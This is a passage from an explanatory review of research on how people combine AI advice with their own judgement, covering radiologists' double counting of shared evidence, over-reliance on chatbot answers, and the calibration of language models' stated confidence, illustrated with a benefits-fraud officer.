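Correlation neglect is worse still, because it can move people in the wrong direction. Suppose that 10% of patients have some abnormality. A radiologist looks at a shadow on an X-ray and puts the probability at 60%, while the machine's estimate from the same image is 30%. A radiologist who treats the machine's estimate as independent will compare it with the base rate of 10% and count it as further evidence of the abnormality, with a likelihood ratio of 3.9. That raises the radiologist's estimate to 85%. But both estimates were based on the same shadow and the machine's was lower, so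 the radiologist should normally have lowered the 60% estimate.

The real radiologists behaved much like this. When the AI's estimate was between 20% and 60%, seeing it raised their own estimates on average, although combining the evidence correctly would have lowered them. Agarwal and colleagues fitted several versions of Grether's rule to the data. The version in which radiologists treated the AI's evidence as independent fitted far better than those that allowed for the overlap, and it was the only one that reproduced the harm. Its estimates were 0.88 for *a* and 0.26 for *b*, so the radiologists also showed strong automation neglect. With those exponents, the radiologist in the example would still move in the wrong direction, from 60% to 67%, though by less than without discounting the AI's evidence.

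The researchers then checked where the harm occurred. In 22.5% of readings, the AI's output pointed in opposite directions depending on whether they treated it as independent evidence or allowed for the overlap. Seeing the AI's output increased the radiologists' average error in those readings by 0.042, on a scale from 0 to 1. In another 25.1%, treating the AI as independent gave the right direction without overstating the evidence, and the error fell by 0.095. In the remaining 52.4%, it gave the right direction but overstated the evidence, and the error rose by 0.032. Weighted by these shares, the changes nearly cancel, which is why the average effect was close to zero.

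Radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that nothing was wrong. This does not fit another possible explanation, that they fear being sued over a missed illness and so let the AI raise their estimates but never lower them. One weakness is that the method assumes a radiologist's reported probabilities capture everything they took from the image that the AI also used. If the probabilities leave some of it out, the researchers have mismeasured the overlap between the radiologist's information and the AI's.

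The two errors can also offset each other. If a radiologist with the estimated exponents and the machine both reach 4 to 1 from the same X-ray, the radiologist ends up at 4.9 to 1, or 83%, close to the correct 80%. Training that only taught radiologists to trust the machine more would push them towards 94%. If the radiologist and the machine had separate evidence, however, 83% would be much too low.

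Telling people about the overlap does not seem to be enough. Agarwal and colleagues had told every radiologist that the AI used only the X-ray and shown them 50 example cases with its output.

The researchers also worked out who should decide each case, assuming that a reading costs $10 of a radiologist's time and that a false alarm is half as bad as a miss. For one common abnormality, the AI should decide nearly every case alone if a miss costs less than about $100. If a miss costs far more, radiologists should handle about half of the cases, and in most of those they should not see the AI's estimate. Radiologists who combined the evidence perfectly would use the AI in every case they handled, so the argument for keeping radiologists and the AI separate depends on radiologists continuing to make mistakes when they combine it. Some make fewer of these mistakes than others, since 48% of the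 radiologists improved with the AI.

### How much overlap is too much

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, offer a general theory of when a machine's output helps. They divide its effect into two parts:

gain from assistance = value of the added information − behavioural penalty

The value of the added information is how much an ideal reasoner who already knew everything the person knows would gain from the machine's output. The behavioural penalty is the loss caused by the difference between the person's decision and the ideal reasoner's. The net benefit of assistance is the value of the added information minus the behavioural penalty, so assistance does harm when the penalty is larger. This equation is exact when the loss from an error grows with the square of the error, and for some related measures.

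The value a machine adds to a person's own evidence can be very different from its accuracy alone. Amin and colleagues imagine a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and a machine each flag 70% of the ill and 1% of the healthy. One flag raises the probability of disease only to 6.5%, which might never justify treatment. If the doctor and the machine use separate evidence, two flags raise it to 83%, which can justify treatment. If they use identical evidence, the probability is still 6.5% after two flags, and a doctor who overlooks this will treat about 14 healthy people for every ill one.

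To study cases in between, the researchers picture the evidence as a large pool of equally informative clues. The person and the machine each have some of them. The overlap coefficient, λ, is the share of the machine's clues that the person already has. The person in this model weights each source by its accuracy but wrongly assumes that the two sources are independent.

Let *p*, *h* and *m* be the precision of the prior, the human and the machine, where precision means one divided by the variance of the error. With *T* = *p* + *h* + *m*, the expected squared error of the assisted person is:

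1/*T* + 2λ*m*/*T*²

The first term is the error the person would make if all the machine's clues were new. The second is the error added by the overlap. The error is 1/(*p* + *h*) for a person alone and 1/(*p* + *m*) for a machine alone.

Setting *p* and *h* to 1 gives the following results as the machine gets better:

| Overlap | Person alone is best | Person with machine is best | Machine alone is best |
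|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | never | *m* below 1.55 | *m* above 1.55 |
| 67% | *m* below 0.68 | *m* from 0.68 to 1.10 | *m* above 1.10 |
| 85% | *m* below 1 | never | *m* above 1 |

Below 50% overlap, even a weak machine helps, because it adds more new clues than it repeats. Above 50%, a weak machine increases the person's error. At 67% overlap, for example, a machine half as precise as the person raises the error from 0.5 to 0.507. A more precise machine adds enough new information to make up for the double counting, but only within a narrow range of precision, above which the machine does better alone. Above a second overlap limit, 75% with these values, combining the two is never the best choice.

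Amin and colleagues conclude that machines in every field will eventually become good enough to do better alone, as long as people keep neglecting the overlap between the machine's evidence and their own. A machine would never do better alone than with an ideal reasoner, whose own clues would always add something. The conclusion also assumes that the overlap stays roughly constant as machines improve. The researchers argue that it will, so long as better machines draw more clues from the same pool, but a new kind of sensor or a change in what people look for could alter it. For example, a benefits officer who telephones the claimant instead of rereading the file learns things the model cannot have used.

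Nobody has measured λ in a real hospital or office, so we can't tell which row of the table applies to a given workplace. The model probably also exaggerates the harm at high overlap, because it assumes that people give the machine full weight. The radiologists gave it about a quarter, which limits the double counting.

Amin and colleagues use the theory to recommend that developers train models to predict what people miss, because a model that repeats what an officer can see in the file will score well in tests but add little. They also suggest interfaces that help people see which information is new.

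### When the advice contradicts a firm opinion

Grether's rule assumes that a person's weights are the same whatever they believed beforehand. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, found that they are not. (DGP stands for "data-generating process", here the unknown process by which the AI reaches its advice.)

In one experiment, 377 people in the United States each saw 160 photographs of faces. For each face, participants gave the probability that the person was over 21. They then read a message from an "AI Assistant" stating whether the person was more likely over or under 21, and could revise their answer. This produced 60,252 pairs of beliefs, before and after the advice. The AI was right 76% of the time. Participants' first answers were on the right side of 50% in 62% of cases, and their final answers in 66%. So the advice helped, but most participants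 would have done better by copying it.

In 79% of cases, people did not change their answer at all. How much they moved on average depended on what they had thought before:

- If they were at least 90% sure and the AI agreed, they moved by less than one percentage point.
- If they leaned slightly the other way, they moved about eight points towards the advice.
- If they had put the probability of "over 21" at 10% or less and the AI's answer was "over 21", their average estimate rose from 2.5% to 32%.
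- If they had put it at 90% or more and the AI's answer was "under 21", it fell from 98% to 78%.

Bayes' rule predicts nearly the reverse. The AI answered "over 21" for about 83% of people over 21 and 30% of people under 21, a likelihood ratio of 2.75. Treated as independent evidence, that answer should raise an estimate of 2.5% to only 7%, but an estimate of 45% to 69%. The average participant moved much too far in the first situation and much too little in the second. To match the averages with *a* at 1, *b* would have to be about 2.9 for confident participants and 0.3 for undecided ones, so the same group would show both automation bias and automation neglect.

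Changing *a* does not make the rule fit the results. An *a* below 1 pulls extreme opinions towards the middle, which would explain why people moved so far after the AI contradicted them. But it would also pull them back after the AI agreed with them, and they hardly moved then. Kovach and colleagues call such models quasi-Bayesian, because they keep the structure of Bayes' rule but distort the weights. Their version also allowed for a general leaning towards one answer, and it captured 42% of the predictable variation in how people revised their beliefs.

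A simpler model captured 91%. It assumes that people take "more likely over 21" to mean that the probability should be at least 50%. If their estimate is already that high, they leave it alone. If not, they move it part of the way to 50%. With the best-fitting weight, someone who began at 2.5% would end at 29%, close to the observed 32%. People who reason like this use the advice only to check which side of 50% they are on, and learn nothing when it agrees with them. When the researchers fitted a more flexible version to each participant separately, it described about two-thirds of them better than the quasi-Bayesian model did.

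This is weaker evidence against the radiology results than it may seem. The radiologists saw a probability for each abnormality, while Kovach's participants saw only a label, which leads people to ask whether they agree with it. Moving a long way from an extreme opinion may also have been sensible. Participants typically gave their first answer in about four seconds, and 14% of those answers were between 96% and 100%. People who are right 62% of the time should not be that sure so often, so many of the extreme answers were probably unjustified.

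If an officer and a model rely on different evidence, their agreement should make the officer more confident, as with the two flags for the rare disease. An officer whose confidence does not change after agreement may keep asking for documents when the case is already clear.

### Adopting the machine's answer

Both of these experiments found that people often gave machines too little weight, but *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) found that people gave them too much. Shaw and Nave ran three experiments in which a total of 1,372 people tried to solve seven puzzles designed to suggest a quick but wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

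Some participants could consult a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, but they did not have to use it or accept its answers. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some randomly chosen puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time.

In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles. People with access to it solved 71% when its answer was right and 32% when it was wrong. They opened it for just over half of the puzzles, and when they did, they adopted 93% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender, meaning that someone adopts a machine's answer with little scrutiny and stops reasoning about the question.

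The 80% figure needs careful interpretation because people chose when to open the chatbot, and those who did probably had no firm answer of their own. The fall from 46% to 32% is stronger evidence because the researchers randomly assigned both the access and the wrong answers, and the comparison includes everyone who ignored the chatbot.

In the second experiment, a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle lowered accuracy but had no clear effect on how well people told right advice from wrong. In the third, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had got it right. These participants rejected 42% of the wrong answers they looked up, compared with 20% among people without payment or feedback. But with wrong advice available, they solved only 46% of the puzzles, compared with 64% when they had no chatbot.

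Access to the chatbot also made people more confident. In the first experiment, average confidence was 77% with it and 65% without it, although about half of its answers were wrong. By contrast, *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025) reports that eleven radiologists who used a model's support became more confident when they were right and less confident when they were wrong. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, returned to Agarwal's 227 radiologists and found that, among radiologists with similar accuracy, those whose confidence better matched their accuracy gained more from the AI.

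### Which error to expect

The experiments differ in so many ways that nobody can say for certain which differences matter, but some are more likely than others.

| Experiment | Task | Machine's output | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | Radiologists assess X-rays | A probability | Too little weight, with shared evidence counted twice |
| Kovach and colleagues | Untrained people judge age from faces | A label | Usually no change, but large movements from firm opinions that the advice contradicts |
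| Shaw and Nave | Untrained people solve puzzles | An answer with an explanation, on request | Adopting wrong answers |

One likely cause is whether people already have an opinion. Kovach's participants had to commit to a judgment before they saw the advice, and judging a face takes little effort. Radiologists are trained to form their own impression of an X-ray. The puzzles take work, and people who opened the chatbot before doing any of it had no reasoning of their own to compare with its answer.

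The form of the response also affects how far people follow a machine. A radiologist using a slider can move a quarter of the way towards the machine's estimate, but someone who has to type in the price of a ball can only adopt the chatbot's answer or reject it. Real supervision often ends in a choice between two options, because an officer must eventually pay or decline. So an officer who gives the model too little weight when estimating a probability could still follow it in most cases, if their own opinion is seldom strong enough to outweigh it.

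Higher stakes have not reliably helped. Agarwal and colleagues offered some radiologists a chance of a $120 bonus for accuracy, but this made no significant difference to the effect of the AI. Payment and feedback together helped in Shaw and Nave's third experiment, but nobody received one without the other. The feedback may explain most of the improvement, since it exposed the chatbot's mistakes. The stakes in these studies were small compared with those of a doctor who may harm a patient, or an employee who has a daily target to meet.

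On this evidence, an officer who reads the file and forms a view before seeing a model's score will probably give the score too little weight. Officers are more likely to adopt a recommendation if they open a difficult case and find it at the top, with reasons. Asking for the officer's view first should therefore reduce blind acceptance, but it risks wasting some of what the model could add. It also does not prevent double counting, because the officer and the model may still have relied on the same facts.

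### A wrong picture of the machine

Some of these apparent errors of reasoning may come from mistaken beliefs about how informative the machine's output is. An officer might think a flag has a likelihood ratio of 3 when it is really 18. Starting from a base rate of 1%, the officer would apply Bayes' rule correctly and arrive at 3% instead of 15%. A researcher who knows the true ratio would calculate a *b* of 0.38 and diagnose automation neglect. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge this problem and take no position on whether their radiologists reasoned badly or held mistaken beliefs about the AI.

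The same applies to over-reliance. Someone who thinks a chatbot gets 95% of such puzzles right, and gives their own guess a 50% chance, has good reason to adopt its answer. Shaw and Nave made their chatbot give wrong answers about half the time, without telling participants. Those who assumed it would perform as well as ChatGPT usually does were mistaken, though they could have avoided many errors by checking the arithmetic.

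Even the double counting could partly reflect the radiologist's beliefs. A radiologist who knows that the machine used the same X-ray might discount all its output by a fixed amount. In Grether's rule, this radiologist looks the same as one who thinks the machine is independent but unreliable. The fixed discount is still a mistake, because the overlap sometimes reverses what the machine's output means, but correcting it requires different training.

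Kovach and colleagues told half of their participants how accurate the AI was, repeating its success rates for people over and under 21 with each piece of advice. These participants revised their beliefs in much the same way as the rest. But they barely differed from the rest in how accurate they thought the AI had been. Their average estimate afterwards was 68%, compared with 67% among those who had not been told, and the true figure was 76%. The test therefore does not rule out that participants revised their beliefs as they did because they misjudged the AI's accuracy.

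Nor did the figures give participants what an ideal reasoner needs, which is the machine's record in cases that looked to them as this one does. A benefits office could supply something closer to that by recording each officer's view before showing the flag, then investigating a random sample of the disagreements. The screen could then show, in counts, what happened when officers had thought a request honest and the model flagged it:

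*Of the last 100 requests like this that we investigated, 20 were fraudulent.*

The numbers are invented, but a count like this already accounts for the overlap because it includes only cases where an officer had read the file and reached the opposite conclusion. An officer using it would not have to work out which facts the model had used.

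## How machines state their uncertainty and how people read it

Suppose a model estimates a 62% probability that a payment request is fraudulent. The officer's screen could show that figure, describe the request as "probably fraudulent" or only recommend a check. It could also list the explanations that remain possible, such as fraud and an honest mistake. Each display gives the officer different information, and people do not always interpret it as the designer intended.

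A recommendation without a probability gives an officer the least information. With the costs used earlier for benefit advances, an officer should check a request if the probability of fraud is above about 5% and refuse it above 75%. The screen would recommend a check at both 6% and 74%, so an officer with time for only half of the checks could not tell which requests to open first. The recommendation also assumes that a mistake does the same harm in every case. Turning away an honest claimant who has a newborn baby and no food does more harm than usual, so the threshold for refusal should be higher. But an officer who sees only "refuse" cannot tell whether the probability was 76% or 99%.

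### The calibration gap

A chatbot usually explains its answer in a few sentences, and the reader has to guess from the wording how likely it is to be right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared these guesses with the models' internal confidence.

A language model computes a probability for each possible next word, or piece of a word, before it writes one. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers took the model's probabilities for the letters A to D and scaled them to add up to 100%. For trivia questions, they showed the model its own short answer, asked whether the answer was true or false, and took the probability of "true". They used GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 for the multiple-choice questions and GPT-4o mini for the trivia.

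To measure readers' confidence, the researchers asked 301 people in the United States to estimate how likely the model's answers were to be correct. Each participant saw 40 questions with the model's answer and, usually, an explanation, but not the model's internal probabilities.

The calibration gap is the difference between how well the model's internal confidence matches its accuracy and how well the readers' confidence matches it. The readers' confidence was a much worse match for all three models, and on the multiple-choice questions this was mainly because they trusted the answers too much. The choice of questions may explain part of this overconfidence. The researchers picked questions on which the models' internal confidence varied widely, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right, so anyone who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would have been overconfident.

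Readers were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the choice of questions does not explain why. For a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the model's internal confidence was higher for the right one about 75% of the time on the multiple-choice questions and 78% on the trivia. Readers' confidence was higher for the right one only 59% to 60% of the time, when chance would give 50%. The models' explanations left out useful information that their internal probabilities contained.

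In a second set of experiments, the researchers varied the stated confidence and length of the explanations. The explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Some were long (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), some were about 30 words, and some gave only the answer and the statement of confidence. Readers trusted the answers less when the wording expressed less confidence. They trusted longer explanations more, although length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

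The researchers had chosen the wording without regard to the model's internal confidence, so the two matched in some cases by chance. They kept only those cases to simulate a chatbot that words its answers honestly. In these cases, readers' confidence was better calibrated and distinguished right answers from wrong ones more reliably. People might do better still after experience with a chatbot whose wording they could rely on, but a simulation cannot test that.

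Matching the wording to the model's confidence did not make readers' answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. Most participants knew little about the subjects. They agreed with the model 82% of the time, and when they chose a different answer they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. Knowing which answers to doubt is little use to people who can't find better ones. It would be more useful to an officer who can telephone the claimant or ask for a bank statement.

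### What "likely" means

Matching words to confidence works only if the reader and the model attach similar numbers to the words. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 language models, the newest of them GPT-5.5, to put a number from 0 to 100 on 11 expressions of uncertainty. They compared the results with averages for people that an earlier review had pooled from 20 studies.

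The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did and matched people's ratings for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They rated most of the others somewhat higher than people did. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 percent among the models and 37 percent among people. The human average falls between two readings of the word, because some people take it to mean a chance close to zero and others take it to mean about half.

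If a model uses "unlikely" for a higher probability than its reader has in mind, the reader will underestimate the risk, as when a patient worries too little about side effects described as unlikely. Petridis and colleagues found weak evidence that the difference between models' and readers' probabilities is about two percentage points larger for negative words such as "unlikely" than for positive ones.

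They also gave each model a number, asked for a word to describe it, and later asked what number the word represents. GPT-5.5 was off by 4.5 points on average, and Llama 3 8B, a small open model, was off by 28, which is worse than answering 50 every time.

These tests show how models interpret the words in isolation. A supervisor also needs to know how often a model is right when it uses them. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, prompted models to include such expressions in their answers, then fitted to each expression the probability that best predicted which answers were correct. For GPT-4o on a set of science questions, the fitted probability was 68% for "almost certain" and 36% for "very likely". People take these expressions to mean 92% and 85%.

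The individual figures are uncertain. They all come from one model on one set of questions, and the fitted value of zero for plain "likely" probably reflects only a handful of answers. Still, the two studies are compatible, because a model can interpret "very likely" much as people do and yet attach it to answers that are usually wrong.

Models also hedge less than they should. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews studies in which language models gave decisive answers with few qualifying words and reported near-maximum confidence, however good or bad their explanations were. An answer without a hedge like "probably" is therefore weak evidence that the model's internal confidence was high.

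### Percentages

A percentage avoids the ambiguity of words. It can come from a model built to estimate probabilities, like the fraud model, or from a chatbot asked how sure it is. Steyvers's three models are now several generations old, and newer studies have tested the percentages that chatbots write.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. Subtracting nine points from every figure would not correct this, because the models were overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. People show the same pattern. It arises whenever confidence follows difficulty only loosely, because accuracy then falls faster than confidence as the questions get harder.

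To vary the difficulty without changing the task, the researchers gave models a person's sex and current age and asked them to guess the person's age at death. The models then stated the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, which the researchers could check against US life tables. On average, the models gave a 34% probability of being within one year, when the true figure was under 10%. Overall, models designed to reason at length before answering judged their own accuracy much better. Their confidence averaged 54% and their accuracy 54%, compared with 67% and 53% for the other models.

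The most accurate model does not necessarily state the best probabilities. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) scored models by the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, so lower is better. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate, answering 83% of questions correctly, but Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.103. A human tester answered only 71% correctly but scored 0.105, better than all but a couple of the models.

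A model that looks well calibrated across many subjects may still give useless confidence figures within one. Michael and colleagues found a strong relationship between confidence and accuracy, but they had pooled questions of very different difficulty. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on one kind of task, judging a writer's age. For five of the six, stated confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or higher when the answer was wrong. Some models consistently gave higher figures than others, so a reader could learn more from a figure about which model had produced it than about whether the answer was right. An office deals mostly with one kind of case, so it should test a model's confidence figures on its own cases before showing the figures to anyone.

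Models are more confident in an answer when it is their own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that some models gave certain wrong answers close to 0% confidence when a user proposed them, but up to 60% when the same kind of answer appeared as their own. A supervisor who asks a chatbot "are you sure?" is asking it to judge its own answer, which makes an overconfident reply more likely.

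Training can improve these figures considerably. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained a model to end each response with a confidence *p* between 0 and 1. It earned a reward of 2*p* − *p*² for a right answer and −*p*² for a wrong one. If the model is right with probability *q*, the expected reward is:

*q*(2*p* − *p*²) − (1 − *q*)*p*² = 2*pq* − *p*²

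The model's average reward is highest when its stated confidence equals its chance of being right. A model that is right half the time scores 0.25 on average if it states 50% confidence and 0 if it states 100%. After training, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 38 percentage points to 5. Accuracy rose only from 35% to 36%, but the share of wrong answers given with more than 70% confidence fell from 89% to 4%.

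How readers use a good percentage is less clear. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites earlier findings that percentages can improve people's decisions and help them trust a machine when they should, but that people find them hard to interpret and act on. The effect of showing uncertainty also depends on which part of an answer is marked. In a large experiment, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that marking individual words or parts of words made people agree with the AI more often without making them better at spotting its errors. Marking the relations stated in an answer led people to do fewer web searches and open fewer links, seemingly because they treated the marks as a substitute for checking.

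### When a calibrated percentage is still hard to use

Trusting a machine's prediction more when it states a higher percentage, as most people assume they should, can prevent a person from making the best decisions, even if the machine is perfectly calibrated. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) prove this in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*.

In this example, the model scores 200 requests for money. It gives half of them a 40% chance of fraud and the other half 60%, and each figure exactly matches the fraud rate in its group. The officer reads each file before seeing the score and judges it honest-looking or suspicious. The table shows how many requests of each kind are fraudulent.

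| | Model gives 40% | Model gives 60% | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| File looks honest | 20 of 75 (27%) | 5 of 25 (20%) | 25 of 100 |
| File looks suspicious | 20 of 25 (80%) | 55 of 75 (73%) | 75 of 100 |
| All | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 100 of 200 |

The officer's judgement is good, since suspicious files are three times as likely to be fraudulent as honest-looking ones. But among suspicious files, fraud is more common when the model gives the lower score.

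This can happen if the officer and the model use some of the same evidence. When the model gives 60%, the officer may be suspicious for the same reasons that raised the score. When the officer is suspicious despite a score of 40%, they have probably noticed something the model does not use, such as an altered document.

If the officer must either pay or refuse, and refuses when the probability of fraud is above 75%, the best policy is to refuse suspicious requests that score 40% and pay those that score 60%. Hardly anyone would discover this policy, and an officer who did would have trouble explaining it to a claimant. With the earlier costs of £1,710 for refusing an honest request and £570 for paying a fraudulent one, this policy loses £39,900 on the 100 suspicious files. Any policy that treats a higher score as a stronger reason to refuse loses at least £42,750.

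A better model might not solve the problem. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez show that it can arise even if the model's figure is the true probability given all the data it has, because the person's opinion also depends on other things.

The problem disappears under a condition they call human-alignment. Let *h* be the person's confidence that a request is fraudulent before seeing the score, and *b* the model's. The condition is:

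P(fraud | *h*, *b*) ≤ P(fraud | *h*′, *b*′) whenever *h* ≤ *h*′ and *b* ≤ *b*′

The condition is that if the person and the model are both at least as confident of fraud in one group of cases as in another, fraud must be at least as common in the first group. When this holds, at least one best policy never makes refusal less likely as confidence rises. If the condition fails only slightly, the loss is correspondingly small.

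One way to meet it is to calibrate the model separately for each level of the person's confidence, which is a form of multicalibration. In the example, the screen would show 80% or 73% for a suspicious file, and 27% or 20% for an honest-looking one. Like the count of past disagreements suggested earlier, this requires records of officers' first opinions and of true outcomes. The officer should then use the figure without adjusting it, because it already accounts for their suspicion.

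### Testing alignment

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez looked for the problem in existing data from 471 people who had an AI's confidence to help them judge paintings, sarcasm, photographs of cities and census records. The more confident the AI was in an answer, the further people moved towards it, whatever they had thought before. The condition held almost perfectly in the cities task and failed to varying degrees in the other three. People with the AI did better than the AI alone only in the cities task. The four tasks differ in many other ways, so this is only suggestive.

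*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) reports an experiment in which 703 participants played a card game. In each round, the computer picks a card from a pile of 65 red and black cards and shows the player 21 cards from the pile. The player guesses the colour of the picked card and says how sure they are, then sees the AI's percentage and can change the guess. Each participant played 24 rounds and earned 12 pence per point.

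The researchers made the AI perfectly calibrated by using two piles for every figure it gave, one with more red cards than the figure implied and one with fewer by the same number. They varied alignment by changing which cards players saw. In the poorly aligned group, the visible cards made the redder pile look less red than it was and the other look redder. A second group saw a fair sample, and a third saw cards skewed the other way.

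In the cases that mattered most, when someone first guessed the less common colour in the pile, players in the two better-aligned groups switched to the better guess at least 15 percentage points more often than other players. But these groups had also seen different cards, so they differed in more than alignment.

In a cleaner test, a fourth group saw cards skewed in the same way as the poorly aligned group's, but the researchers had recalibrated the AI's figures using data from 302 other players. This cut the largest violation of the condition from 20 percentage points to 12, and players made the better final guess only about two percentage points more often. Recalibration seems to help, but so far there is little evidence of a large benefit.

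Alignment could also make it easier to learn when to follow a machine. Suppose an officer distinguishes four levels of their own confidence and the model has ten. Without alignment, the officer may have to learn separately what to do in each of the 40 combinations, whereas with it they need only four thresholds, one for each level of their own confidence, and refuse when the model's level is above the threshold.

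Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, calculate how much alignment speeds up learning. They measure regret, the total loss compared with the best policy over *T* decisions. If the person has |*H*| confidence levels and the machine has |*B*|, worst-case regret grows at least as fast as √(|*H*| × |*B*| × *T*). Under perfect alignment, a simple method keeps regret within a constant multiple of √(|*H*| × *T* × log *T*). This limit doesn't depend on |*B*|, so giving the machine's confidence as a more finely graded percentage no longer slows learning.

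The researchers ran learning algorithms on the data from the card game and the four earlier tasks. Algorithms that looked for thresholds lost less than one that learned each combination separately, except on the census records, where alignment was worst. Nobody has yet shown that people learn faster this way. The theory also assumes the learner finds out the true answer after every decision, which a benefits officer rarely does.

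### Sets of possible answers

A doctor looking at a photograph of a rash may have to consider dozens of diagnoses. A machine can list several possible diagnoses instead of giving one with a percentage. Conformal prediction builds this list so that it contains the correct diagnosis at a chosen rate, such as 95%, and it works with almost any model.

The developer takes past cases that the model did not train on and scores each as one minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct diagnosis. With 999 past cases and a target of 95%, the threshold is the 950th lowest score. For a new patient, the list includes every diagnosis whose score is no higher than the threshold. If the threshold is 0.9, the list includes every diagnosis to which the model assigns a probability of at least 10%.

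The method works because, if the new patient resembles the past ones, the score of the true diagnosis is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000 scores. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 950. The guarantee can fail if the patients change, for example because the clinic starts to serve an older population.

The 95% is an average over patients. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 patients have an obvious condition, and their lists include it 99% of the time. The other 100 are difficult cases, and their lists include the true condition only 59% of the time. That makes 891 + 59 = 950 correct lists, or 95%, but a doctor who reads "95%" beside a difficult patient's list will think it much more reliable than it is. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) notes that even published research sometimes makes this mistake by describing the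 guarantee as personalised. Developers can guarantee coverage within chosen groups of patients, but they need more data.

Nor does the list show which of its members is most likely. Hullman and colleagues ask what a reader could reasonably do with it, using an example with three possible states. With diagnoses added, suppose that half of such patients have eczema, a third have psoriasis and a sixth have melanoma, and the machine lists psoriasis and melanoma. The reader's probabilities depend on how they interpret the list:

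| What the reader does | Eczema | Psoriasis | Melanoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the list | 50% | 33% | 17% |
| Applies the 95% to this list and keeps the usual proportions within it | 5% | 63% | 32% |
| Treats everything on the list as equally likely and the rest as impossible | 0% | 50% | 50% |

None of these is correct in general. An ideal reasoner with only the list would need to know how often each condition was the correct one when the machine had produced this list before, and the coverage guarantee does not provide that. The guarantee also does not account for the further evidence a doctor has from examining the patient.

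A cautious reader can decide without probabilities by choosing the action whose worst result, across the listed conditions, is least bad. If melanoma is on the list, that probably means sending the patient to a specialist. Hullman and colleagues cite a proof that this rule is the best policy for someone who has only the list and wants the strongest guarantee against a bad outcome. There is no such rule for someone who wants the best result on average. Doctors interviewed in an earlier study described something similar to the cautious approach, using lists to rule out dangerous conditions before choosing a treatment.

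In an image-labelling experiment, some people chose an answer and then checked whether it was on the list, while others read the list first to narrow down what to look for. Some systems allow only answers from the list. Such lists are less useful to the benefits officer, because there are only two possible answers, and a list containing both means only that the model could not rule out either.

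## People's confidence in their own judgement and the decision to overrule

Suppose a benefits officer has read a file and thinks the request is honest, but a model classifies it as fraudulent. If approving a fraudulent request is as bad as rejecting an honest one, the officer should overrule the model when their judgement of this request is more likely to be right than the model's classification. To apply this rule, officers need to know how accurate they are, but people often overestimate their accuracy.

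For example, suppose the officer is right about 70% of requests and the model about 80%, and their mistakes are independent. In 100 requests, only the officer will be right in 14, and only the model in 24. The officer is therefore right in 14 of 38 disagreements, or 37%, and should usually accept the model's decision. An officer who believes they are right 90% of the time will expect to be right in 69% of disagreements, and so will overrule the model. If they do this every time, the final decisions will be right 70% of the time, the same as without the model.

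### Measuring confidence

Researchers test how well people know their own accuracy by asking for many judgements and a stated confidence in each. They group the judgements by confidence and calculate what share of each group was right. A calibration curve plots these shares against the stated confidence. A well-calibrated person's curve is a diagonal line, and an overconfident person's lies below it.

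The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, turns this into a single number. It is the average squared difference between confidence and result that *ConfidenceBench* used for language models, with a right judgement counting as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. Here are three invented officers who each judge 20 requests and get 14 right:

| Officer | Stated confidence | Judgements right | Brier score |
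|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 90% every time | 14 of 20 | 0.25 |
| Ben | 70% every time | 14 of 20 | 0.21 |
| Cara | 90% for ten requests, 50% for the other ten | 9 of 10 and 5 of 10 | 0.17 |

Each of Anna's right judgements adds (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 to her total, and each wrong one adds (0 − 0.9)² = 0.81. With 14 right and 6 wrong, her total is 14 × 0.01 + 6 × 0.81 = 5, and dividing by 20 gives a score of 0.25. By this measure, her stated confidence was no better than saying 50% every time, which would also have scored 0.25.

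Ben is perfectly calibrated, but he can't tell his good judgements from his bad ones. If the model is right about 80% of requests of every kind, neither he nor Anna should ever overrule it. Cara is only as accurate as they are, but she should overrule the model when she is 90% sure and follow it otherwise. She and the model would then get 17 of the 20 right, or 85%, which is better than either would do alone.

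### Three kinds of overconfidence

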